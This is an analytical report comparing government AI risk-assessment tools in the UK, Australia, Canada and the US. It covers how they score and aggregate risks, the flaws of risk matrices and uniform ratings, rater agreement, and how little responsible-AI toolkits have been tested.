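Teams may also weight a risk score by how much that kind of risk matters to the organization. For example, an internal system might give financial risks less weight and contestability more. With a weight of 1.5, a contestability score of 12 becomes 18. Teams would be wise to fix the weights in advance, as with the thresholds for gates.

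Whether a score is acceptable depends on the department's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. If the limit were 12, the wrong-deadline risk would be too high at 16 and acceptable at 10. The guidance says that departments should ideally set their appetite for the whole organization and have their board sign it off. It also calls this the most challenging part of any risk toolkit. The team should bring any risk above the limit back within it, for example by adding safeguards, passing some of the risk to a supplier or dropping the use altogether.

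### Australia: the highest rating counts

Australian officials rate eight kinds of risk:

- poorer access to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping
- harm to people, businesses or the environment
- loss of privacy
- security risks from the data
- security risks from the system itself
- damage to public confidence in government

Users of Australia's AI impact assessment tool choose one of five likelihood levels and one of five consequence levels for each of eight risks, and a grid converts each pair into a rating of low, medium or high. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) requires the overall rating to match the highest of the eight, so a single high rating makes the overall rating high even if the other seven are low.

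The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment* sets out the grid from the draft that agencies tested in 2024. Its likelihood levels are rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain, and they combine with the consequence levels like this:

| Consequence | Rated low if the harm is | Rated medium if the harm is | Rated high if the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Possible or less likely | Likely or almost certain | Never |
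| Minor | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more likely | Never |
| Moderate | Rare | Anything from unlikely to likely | Almost certain |
| Major | Never | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more likely |
| Severe | Never | Rare | Unlikely or more likely |

Only 6 of the 25 combinations are rated low, and a risk with major consequences is never rated low, however rare it is. Since one medium rating is enough to make the overall rating medium, a system is rated low only if all eight of its risks fall among those six combinations.

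Suppose an Australian agency ran the benefits chatbot. The policy would cover it because the public would deal with it directly and no person would check its answers first. Suppose the officials also judge that harm to people is likely, since some families will probably act on a wrong answer. They then have to choose a consequence level. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes moderate harm as "noticeable negative effects on the public" and major harm as "significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage". A family that misses a year's education grant could fit either description. On the 2024 grid, moderate harm gives a medium rating and major harm gives a high one, so the whole assessment could depend on whether officials consider the harm "noticeable" or "significant". The DTA tells officials to choose the higher rating when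 they are unsure or disagree, so they would rate the chatbot high.

In its draft tool, the DTA told officials to take safeguards into account when they rated each risk, including safeguards they had only planned. In the final tool, officials rate inherent risk, which assumes only the agency's existing or standard controls. For the chatbot, they could count ordinary network security but not a new arrangement for passing reservists' questions to a person. Under the draft, a team could avoid the full assessment by promising enough safeguards. Now it has to change what the system does, for example by narrowing its function, until every risk is rated low. Officials still have to decide which controls count as standard, though.

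If all eight risks are low, the assessment can end after the first four of the tool's twelve sections. If any risk is medium or high, the officials must complete the other eight sections, reduce the system's scope or function until every risk is low, or abandon the project. The full assessment covers matters such as testing, privacy and how people can challenge a decision.

The officials then rate the residual risk. They list each medium or high risk, summarize the safeguards and explain how these have changed the rating. They also give the system an overall residual rating. The instructions for this step, on the DTA's page *10. Human-centred values*, only tell them to "choose" one and do not repeat the rule that the overall rating must match the highest individual rating. An agency could presumably rate the overall residual risk as low while one of the listed risks was still medium.

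The extra duties depend on the inherent rating, so good safeguards don't remove them. With a medium rating, an agency only has to consider whether a board or senior executive should oversee the system. With a high rating, the agency can still deploy the system, but that oversight is compulsory, as is the yearly review after deployment. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), agencies must also give their accountable official the reasons for a high rating, the proposed safeguards and the remaining risks, and tell the DTA once they decide to deploy.

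### Canada: points for answers

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has no likelihood scale. Each answer about risk carries points, and the total is the raw impact score. In the version of May 2026, the maximum is 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
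| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Questions about data can add slightly more to the score than questions about the effects on people's rights, health and income. The assessment's separate mitigation score, worth up to 77 points, covers matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and the right to challenge a decision.

The team deducts 15% from the raw impact score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. The resulting current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is up to 50%, Level III is up to 75%, and Level IV is anything higher.

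The benefits chatbot would probably fall outside the Canadian rules because it doesn't make or support decisions. A tool that recommends which housing claims to refuse would be covered. Suppose that tool has a raw score of 90, and its team has earned 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%:

- **With 61 mitigation points:** no deduction, and 90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is Level III
- **With 62 mitigation points:** 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%, which is Level II

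One more mitigation point moves the tool down a level, because the 80% rule applies the deduction all at once. The deduction only changes the level of some systems. A system with a raw score of 110, for example, would be at Level III with or without it. A team with 20 mitigation points has no immediate scoring reason to reach 40, since neither score earns a deduction. The employment insurance model, which the Government of Canada assessed under an earlier version, reached Level I on a raw score of 30 without any deduction.

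A department's duties increase with the system's level. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, a Level I system needs no public notice, outside review or special staff training. At Level II, the department must tell people in plain language that it uses an automated system, have at least one expert review it, and document its design. Level III adds training courses, recovery plans in case the system fails, and approval by the deputy head, the department's most senior official. It also requires a human to make the final decision. Level IV requires review by at least two experts, recurring training with a way to check that staff have completed it, and approval by the Treasury Board.

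The 62nd mitigation point could therefore determine whether the housing tool may refuse claims without direct human involvement. That is a large consequence for one point, particularly if it comes from an answer about a process the team has planned but not yet tried.

Only a new assessment with updated information can lower a system's level; carrying out the required safeguards does not. Departments must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

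### Who scores and who checks

All four tools rely on self-scoring, meaning that the organization building or buying the system answers the questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes this about Canada's assessment and about tools from the government of Dubai and a university in Ghana. Self-scoring makes sense because the project team knows the most about the system, and an outsider would have to ask it for most of the answers anyway. The drawback is that the team usually wants to launch, which gives it a reason to understate the risks. The same problem arises when a team sets its own gates.

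One remedy is to involve more people in the scoring. The UK toolkit calls for a team that includes lawyers, security staff, data specialists and users of the system. Canada also recommends a mixed team and requires departments to consult their lawyers. Australia requires an assessing officer and an approving officer, and makes consulting outside experts optional. The assessing officer may come from the business area that wants the system, but the approving officer must review a recommendation to stop at the short assessment. Involving more people makes an honest mistake less likely, but those people may all answer to a manager who wants the system running.

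Canada goes furthest towards independent review. From Level II upwards, outside experts must examine the system before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they should start by checking the questionnaire answers against the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that could require a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. This check directly tests whether the rating is accurate, which is the second of the four links between a form and fewer incidents.

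The guide also includes measures to keep reviewers independent. Reviewers must disclose any role in the project, personal or professional ties to the department, and payment for the review. The guide advises departments to choose outsiders and to be wary of trading reviews with each other. At Level IV, the experts must write at least two independent reports. But the department still chooses the reviewers and usually supplies the evidence, and the reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's results. Departments should allow one to three months for the review, which may be too short to uncover a problem that the project team has missed. The department must publish the review or a summary before launch, so other experts can at least see what the reviewers found.

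A more basic weakness is that the score determines whether anyone independent checks it. Suppose a Canadian system should have 45 points, which is 27% and Level II, but its team underestimates one effect and records 42. That is just under 25%, or Level I, which doesn't require peer review, so a system can escape review because its team underrated its risk. Canadian departments must publish the final assessment at every level, so an outsider could still spot the error.

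New South Wales similarly sends systems rated high or critical to a central AI Review Committee for independent review, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. A central committee is probably harder for a project team to influence than a reviewer picked by the department, and because it sees systems from many agencies, it can notice when one agency's ratings look too low. iTnews reports that the New South Wales process also determines the level of oversight "automatically", which removes some discretion, although people still supply the answers. A committee could also review a random sample of the systems that agencies rate as low. Even a few dozen a year would give it some idea of how often those ratings are wrong.

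The table compares the four designs. The Canadian duties are those in the directive's 2023 text.

| Tool | Scale | Aggregation rule | Who scores | Who reviews | What a higher rating requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGR (US) | Four likelihood bands and four consequence levels | Sum within each of six categories, plus a share of the totals of any system it depends on | Risk assessors | The decision maker, who also sets the thresholds | Nothing binding; the decision should go higher if the system misses a threshold |
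| UK toolkit | Likelihood 1–5 × impact 1–5, with optional weights | A separate score for each risk; the worst or weighted outcome within it | A mixed team, ideally under an AI governance officer | The board ideally signs off the risk appetite, against which the team compares each score | Treatment to bring the risk within the department's appetite |
| Australian tool | Low, medium or high in eight categories | The highest inherent rating | An assessing officer | An approving officer; also a board or senior executive if the rating is high | Medium: full assessment if the project goes ahead unchanged. High: also senior oversight, a report to the DTA and a yearly review |
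| Canadian assessment | Up to 169 risk points, in four levels | Sum of points, less 15% if mitigation reaches 80% | The department, preferably through a mixed team | Outside experts from Level II | Level II: notice and peer review. Level III: also a human final decision and the deputy head's approval. Level IV: a second expert and Treasury Board approval |

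## What is lost when every risk category gets the same rating

A uniform rating, in which every risk category receives the same score, can arise in two ways. A team may rate every category of its own system alike, for example by marking all eight Australian risks "medium" for the benefits chatbot. Or an outside reviewer may score how well a toolkit covers each category and give it, say, 2 out of 3 every time. No documented example of either is known, so the argument here is partly theoretical, though similar cases and research on ratings in other fields provide some evidence.

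When all eight of the chatbot's risks are rated medium, its team can't use the ratings alone to "prioritize risks," as CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit instructs. If the team can fix only one risk and picks at random, it has a one in eight chance of picking the worst.

When every risk gets the same rating, a manager reading the form can't tell whether the risks are equal or the team filled it in carelessly. Suppose 10 teams in 100 write "medium" in all eight rows without thinking. If one in five of the other 90 honestly reaches the same result, there will be 18 honest uniform forms and 10 careless ones. If only one of the 90 does, 10 of the 11 uniform forms will be careless. The manager can't tell from the ratings which case is closer to the truth.

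Giving risks the same rating may hide differences in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The closest example to a team's uniform rating comes from a survey of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, with each expert rating only the risks they knew about. Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. But the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition between developers. The margins of error overlap, so these differences may not be real, but the severity averages alone would not have shown them.

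If a toolkit gets the same score in every risk category, a department can't tell from the scores where it would need to add its own questions. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. After Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 88% of the scores were 0 or 1.

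Those scores were low but not uniform. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, averaged 2.3 on keeping AI under control and 0.3 on economic risks. Still, a toolkit could get the same score throughout. No voluntary framework scored 3 on anything, so a voluntary toolkit with one specific requirement for each risk would probably get 2 everywhere, as would one with fifty good questions about security and one poor question about everything else. Franklin acknowledges that the scale can't separate good drafting from bad at the same score, and publishes the excerpts and reasoning behind each score.

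### Why ratings converge

The simplest reason different risk categories get the same rating is that the scale is coarse. The grid in the Australian Government's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has three ratings, and 11 of its 25 squares are medium. A severe harm that is rare therefore gets the same rating as an insignificant harm that is almost certain.

Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If likelihood and consequence scores each followed this pattern independently, 56% of risks (0.75 × 0.75) would fall in four of the 25 squares of a five-by-five matrix. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists this "centering bias" among the known flaws of risk matrices.

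Coarser scales often don't make raters more consistent, which weakens the case for using them. In *German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)*, 55 health workers rated cases on five levels. When the researchers merged these into three, agreement fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Reliability and agreement during the Rapid Entire Body Assessment*, an expert scored the same videos on three occasions. The expert's consistency was 0.89 for the detailed score but 0.73 for the broader risk level, probably because a small change in score near a boundary moves a case into another level.

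Vague anchors, the descriptions of what each level on the scale means, are another cause. The Digital Transformation Agency's table of consequences describes moderate discrimination as "moderate levels of discrimination" that cause noticeable harm, and moderate privacy harm as a breach of "moderate amounts of sensitive data". An official who doesn't know what counts as moderate will learn little from this and may choose the middle column in every row. Clearer instructions may not be enough. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even with specific guidelines.

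Cautious defaults can have the same effect. Australia's rule of choosing the higher rating when unsure is sensible for any one risk, but a team that knows little about its system will be unsure about all eight and may raise every rating to the same level. Readers expect the ratings to show how risky the system is, but they will mostly reflect the team's lack of knowledge.

One general impression can also colour every answer, so that a team that likes its system rates every risk low. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* gives some idea of how strong this effect might be. There, 605 reviewers scored a sound research proposal, and 199 scored a version with a weaker investigator. The investigator's score worsened from 1.57 to 3.93 (lower is better), as it should have, but the score for the research environment also worsened, from 1.53 to 2.49, although that part was the same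 in both versions. The reviewers may have let one flaw affect their view of the rest, or they may have reasonably thought that a weak investigator reflected badly on the institution. The score for innovation hardly changed, so they could still tell most of the categories apart.

General wording also makes toolkits harder for an outside reviewer to assess. A toolkit that tells teams to "manage all relevant risks" technically covers every category but gives no help with any particular one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a large language model to rate how well more than 1,000 governance documents cover each kind of risk. The Initiative found that the model overrated documents that contained governance-related language. It also warned readers to disregard one result, on "governance failure", because the model had misinterpreted the category.

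Language models may also use less of the rating scale than people do. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people and two models rated the relevance of 280 papers, and the models' ratings varied 19% less than the people's. The study measured relevance rather than risk, but a reviewer whose scores vary less is more likely to give every category the same rating.

### Ties and reversals in a risk matrix

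A risk matrix can give very different risks the same score, even when a team rates each one carefully. The UK toolkit multiplies likelihood by impact, and its 25 combinations produce only 14 different scores. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) both score 5. For the benefits chatbot, these might be a leak of every family's records and a page that loads slowly. The office would want a response plan for the leak and a routine repair for the page.

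Some risks deserve the same rating, but multiplying their likelihood and severity levels can give them different scores. Suppose each level on both five-point scales represents five times as much as the level below. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5), a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a risk in the middle of both scales (3 × 3) are then equally large, because each is four steps above the bottom when the steps on both scales are added. But their scores are 5, 5 and 9, so the middling risk looks almost twice as serious as the catastrophe.

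In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get identical ratings. The Defense Department's guide rates both a 0.1% chance and a 20% chance as "very unlikely", although the second is 200 times as likely as the first.

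A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher score. Suppose the benefits office uses the Defense guide and decides that a modest harm affects 10 to 99 families and a major harm 100 to 999:

| Risk | Chance | Families harmed | Average harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule error affects a whole group | 20% | 900 | 180 families | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| A local form is out of date | 60% | 20 | 12 families | 3 × 2 = 6 |

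The rule error is 15 times as large on average but gets half the score. The guide's sample limit requires every risk to score below 6, so under that limit the office could accept the rule error but not the outdated form.

Cox showed that in some circumstances a matrix is "worse than useless", meaning that its users would do better to choose at random. This can happen when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a common pattern. Take a grid with two levels on each scale, where both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, and medium if only one is above. Suppose the two values always add up to 0.75:

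- **Rated low:** 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14
- **Rated medium:** 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

Every risk rated medium in this set is smaller than every risk rated low, so a team that dealt with the medium risks first would always get the order wrong.

Better design can prevent some errors but not all of them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three rules that Cox proposed for a sensible matrix:

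- Every risk in the top band should be larger than every risk in the bottom band.
- A small rise in likelihood and consequence should not move a risk from the bottom band straight to the top.
- Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom bands.

Cox proved that a matrix can follow all three rules only if every cell in its lowest row and column has the lowest rating and no cell in the next row and column has the highest. For a three-by-three matrix with three ratings, only one arrangement works. Ratings cannot match the size of the risks perfectly because risks of equal size lie along a curve, while the borders between cells are straight.

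The Australian grid breaks these rules because it rates a rare but severe harm medium and an unlikely but severe one high. Cox's proof treats risk as likelihood times consequence, and a "rare" event could have almost no chance of happening, so its risk could be close to zero. The grid is not necessarily mistaken, since a government may still want to look closely at any system that could do severe harm. But a medium rating then no longer means a medium amount of expected harm, and an agency should not use it to divide a safety budget.

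### How the aggregation rule changes the result

An aggregation rule, which combines several ratings into one, can remove differences that the team recorded correctly. Suppose low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and three systems each have eight ratings:

| System | Highest rating | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight medium | Medium | 16 | 2 |
| Four high, four low | High | 16 | 2 |
| One high, seven low | High | 10 | 1.25 |

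Adding or averaging the ratings makes the first two systems look the same, and taking the highest rating makes the last two look the same. An official who saw only the combined rating could not tell a system with one serious problem from a system with four.

Using a system's highest risk rating as its overall rating also pushes most systems upwards. If each of eight independent risks has a 20% chance of being medium or above, the chance that all eight are low is 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 17%, so the other 83% of systems are rated medium or above. In practice a system's risks are probably correlated, which would lower the 83%. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 20%.

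An excerpt from a risk tool published by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, describes a similar rule. A risk's impact is its highest score across seven impact categories, and the team then considers that score alongside likelihood. Using the highest score is reasonable for deciding which systems need a closer look, because one severe harm is enough to justify a review. It is much less useful for choosing between systems once most of them have the same rating.

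With a sum, the result depends on how finely the team divides its risks. If an eighth risk with a score of 4 took a category over the Defense guide's sample limit, the team could get back under it by merging "wrong deadline" and "wrong eligibility rule" into one risk called "wrong answer", without making the chatbot any safer. With an average, the team could lower the result by adding trivial risks. If a category has one risk with a score of 12, adding five risks with a score of 1 lowers its average from 12 to 2.8.

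*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which deals with government plans for AI emergencies, points out that when a total has no explicit weights, the choice of items acts as a hidden weighting. For example, two of Australia's eight categories concern security and one concerns privacy. If Australia added up the ratings, security would count twice as much as privacy, although nobody had decided that it should.

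### The case for keeping matrices

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Julian Talbot, who defends matrices on his website, emphasizes this point, but objects that Cox's paper uses a poor example of how to define consequences. Better definitions would help with disagreements over what a level means, but any grid with broad bands will still have range compression.

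Talbot's better argument is that a matrix can promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Suppose a lawyer rates the chatbot's wrong deadlines as a major harm and a developer rates them as minor. If the lawyer explains that a family that misses a deadline can lose a year's grant, the team has learned something important, even if it ends up rating this and every other category "moderate".

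This is a good defence of using a matrix in a workshop, but it is weaker for government forms. The senior official who receives the form probably wasn't at the workshop, and in Australia and Canada the rating determines which duties apply. A team that wants the benefit of the discussion should at least record what people disagreed about.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) used two randomized online experiments, with 2,699 people in all, to test how well matrices communicate risk. In the first, 1,426 people saw flood risks in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text. They then answered eight basic questions and 18 harder ones, such as which of two risks had fallen more. The matrices were not always better than text.

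On the UK's national risk register, each likelihood level is five times as likely as the one below, but the labels 1 to 5 don't show this. In experiments, people understood a risk matrix better when its labels rose in the same proportion as the levels, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Relabelling would be an easy improvement for official grids whose levels rise that way. But the experiments tested members of the public on invented floods, so they don't establish that better labels would lead officials to make safer decisions about AI.

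### Remedies for uniform ratings

Raters seem to agree more when they have specific things to look for. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), several language models judged the risks in medical answers. Their agreement was 0.53 to 0.71 in categories with explicit verbal cues, such as whether an answer stated a dose, but only 0.19 to 0.31 in the two categories that needed clinical judgement. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found a similar pattern among four raters who classified 87 requirements of the European Union's AI Act. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements addressed risks specific to AI.

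Raters can do better still if they answer narrow questions and leave the rating to a formula. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a system that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated threats on 21 specific factors after two practice examples. The severity bands calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. A benefits office could ask how many families would lose money, how much, and whether they could get it back, before anyone chose between "moderate" and "major".

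Severity thresholds are hard to match across different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues set the top severity level at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, so two categories at the same level may still involve very different amounts of harm. When they raised the financial threshold, they also left a gap between the top two levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

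A second rater can expose a careless form, provided the two people work separately. The usual way to compare them is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

**Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two officials each rate 100 risks as medium or not medium, and agree on 84 of them. If each calls half the risks medium, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.68, which is fairly good. If each calls 90 of them medium, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.11. If both call everything medium, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Perfect agreement on a uniform rating is therefore no evidence that the raters can tell risks apart.

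This problem also arose in *The design and implementation of an obstetric triage system*, in which 30 midwives sorted cases into four levels of urgency. At three levels, their answers varied so little that the researchers could not calculate a standard measure of agreement. At the other, the second lowest, they were right only 68% of the time. A department should therefore test its raters on systems that include some clearly safe and some clearly dangerous ones.

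In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls. They gave the same score to only 60% of the controls, but were within one level of each other on 96.7%. According to the paper, these small differences are unlikely to affect its results much. They could matter a great deal in the Australian tool, where one level can decide whether a team stops after four sections or completes all twelve.

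Outside reviewers can also score documents category by category with reasonable consistency. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers with AI research backgrounds independently scored how thoroughly reports evaluated AI's effects on society. Their scores matched in 85% of 390 comparisons. A reviewer of toolkits could follow *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which backs each of its 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Readers could then see whether identical scores across categories reflected equally good provisions or one general sentence applied to every category.

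Sometimes raters disagree because they hold different principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. Adding more experts would not settle a dispute like this. Averaging would make things worse by turning a "low" and a "high" into another "medium". It would be better to give the decision maker both ratings and the reasons for each.

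Forced ranking prevents ties. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random from the 24 risks. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th on severity, which suggests that people ranking risks may consider things that a severity scale leaves out.

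A ranking alone doesn't show how large the risks are, since the worst risk of a harmless system and the worst risk of a dangerous one both come first. Rankings therefore work best alongside ratings. A team that rated eight risks medium could keep those ratings and name the three risks it would fix first, with a sentence on each. This would take a few minutes and restore much of the information lost in the uniform rating.

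Probability estimates retain the most information, and people can check them against what happens. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose two of ten risks lead to an incident within a year:

- **20% for all ten risks:** (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16
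- **60% for the two that happened, 10% for the rest:** (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.04

The uniform forecast gets the total number of incidents exactly right but scores four times worse, because it doesn't separate the risks that happened from those that didn't.

Weather services are already moving in this direction. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a way to derive matrix warnings from probability forecasts and evaluate them consistently. Forecasters can keep the simple warning levels that the public sees and still find out how good their warnings are.

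AI teams have far less data for checking their risk estimates than weather services do. A weather service can check its forecasts within days, while a government department might wait years for one serious AI incident. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours probability models but acknowledges that data on AI-enabled cyberattacks are often unavailable and that experts disagree about how severe the threats are. A benefits office could start by estimating how often its AI system gives seriously wrong answers, which it can count every week, and rely on expert judgement for the risk of a records leak.

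## Tests of responsible-AI tools with the people who use them

Most published tests of responsible-AI tools examine how easy the tools are to use, and very few examine whether the tools change the AI systems people build. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications about 27 tools, ranging from software that measures bias to guides for running workshops. Only four discussed effectiveness directly. One of these studied the use of a workshop guide in a classroom, and another studied the use of a guide in a series of pilot workshops.

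Usability is how easily people can apply a tool, and effectiveness is how far using it produces the result its makers want. Suppose a military benefits office has 10,000 past enquiries, nearly all from full-time soldiers, and wants to stop other teams from using them to test services for reservists. The office describes the enquiries on a data sheet, a template for recording where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for. To test usability, the office could ask ten analysts to fill in the template and see whether they understood it. To test effectiveness, it would have to compare how often teams chose unsuitable data with and without the sheet. Analysts could find the template easy to fill in even if it made no difference to which data teams chose, for instance because people download the data without reading the sheet.

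A poor usability result is stronger evidence about a tool's effectiveness than a good one. In one study that Berman and colleagues reviewed, almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did from the tool alone, and a tool that its users misread is unlikely to help them. But users who read a tool correctly still have to act on it, and most of the tests stopped before that point.

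The tests also tended to leave out the workplace. Participants often worked alone on an invented task with a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. Researchers found many of them through their own contacts, and sometimes all the participants worked for the same large technology company. In one study, participants imagined that they made their team's decisions and then reviewed a colleague's analysis. Real analysts usually have to persuade a manager to spend time on a problem, which can be much harder than finding it.

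Many evaluators also judged tools by how well they fitted into people's existing work, for example by whether users could try them without reading the instructions. This test is sensible for most software but less suited to responsible-AI tools, which exist largely because their makers think the usual way of building AI is inadequate. A tool that fits perfectly into existing work may not change how people build AI.

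Four publications out of 37 is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 that met their criteria, and they finished their search in December 2022. They also looked only at public documents, so companies may have run better tests and not published the results.

### A wider review and the stages it found uncovered

A larger review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), also found little testing. It examined 226 tools and counted only 82 (36.3%) as validated. A tool qualified if its creators reported any check of its usability or effectiveness, including a pilot, an experiment, a test of the code or even a case study of a hypothetical system. The share with evidence of an effect on real systems is therefore probably much smaller.

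The other 144 tools may still work. Some of their creators were experts or had consulted the intended users, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that these creators may not have felt the need for a separate test. Although consultation can improve a questionnaire, it doesn't show how people will answer it when they have a deadline.

The validated tools mostly cover the middle of a system's life:

| Stage | Share of the 82 validated tools that address it |
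|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worth using | 17.1% |
| Turning the need into a technical problem | 32.9% |
| Collecting data | 50.0% |
| Processing data | 53.7% |
| Building the model | 59.8% |
| Testing that it works | 47.6% |
| Checking that it is good enough to launch | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

Only three validated tools addressed both the first stage and the last. Two of them, an accountability framework from GAO and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, also covered every stage in between. Most validated tools (78.0%) addressed developers, but only 18.3% addressed the leaders of organizations and 9.8% addressed the communities that a system affects.

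A team building the benefits chatbot would therefore have many tools for testing the model, but much less help in deciding whether families wanted a chatbot at all or in noticing in January that the allowance rates had changed. Senior officials, who usually have more power than developers to cancel the project, would have fewer validated tools.

### Faulty measures in official tools

A tool that is easy to use can still give the wrong answer. In the World Privacy Forum report *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools from around the world, mostly published by governments and international organizations. More than 38% either mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic for assessing AI. These measures concern fairness and explainability (how well people can understand why a system produced a result).

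Problems often arise because someone has used a measure outside the setting it suits. For example, under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring, the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a department applies the rule to a tool that decides housing claims. Two groups each submit 100 claims, of which 80 are valid. The tool approves all 80 valid claims from the first group but only 66 from the second. Since 66 ÷ 80 = 82.5%, the tool passes, although it has wrongly refused 14 families in the second group and none in the first. Writing "passed fairness test" on the assessment would be true but misleading.

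This is evidence against particular parts of the tools, but it does not show that official tools cause harm. The 38% includes tools that only mention one of the measures, and it does not measure how many teams relied on them. Kaye and Dixon warn more generally that poor tools can create a false sense of confidence. They also found that only some publishers had checked the quality of their tools. The catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is one of the largest collections of such tools, had at least 12 entries that featured the problematic measures.

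### Why few people seem to use the tools

That catalogue had grown to more than 1,000 tools before a review cut it to 939 by July 2025. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a paper from a British research programme, concludes that there is little evidence that any of them are widely used. Berman and colleagues tried to choose popular tools but found no evidence of use for seven of their 27, even when they accepted indirect signs such as citations by other researchers. Some tools may still be widely used, even though nobody has counted their users.

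Lack of interest in ethics is probably not the whole explanation. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues. At an RAi UK workshop in April 2025, people from government, industry and research suggested more practical obstacles. They said companies tend to keep their existing procedures unless a law or a threat to their reputation forces a change. Companies also worry that a toolkit will soon be out of date, and small firms in particular struggle to justify the cost. Senior managers may not know which of many similar tools to choose.

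The participants also named the shortage of evidence as an obstacle. Companies hesitate to adopt an untested tool, but researchers can't easily test it until someone adopts it. Governments can make a tool compulsory so that it is used and can be tested, although agencies do not always comply.

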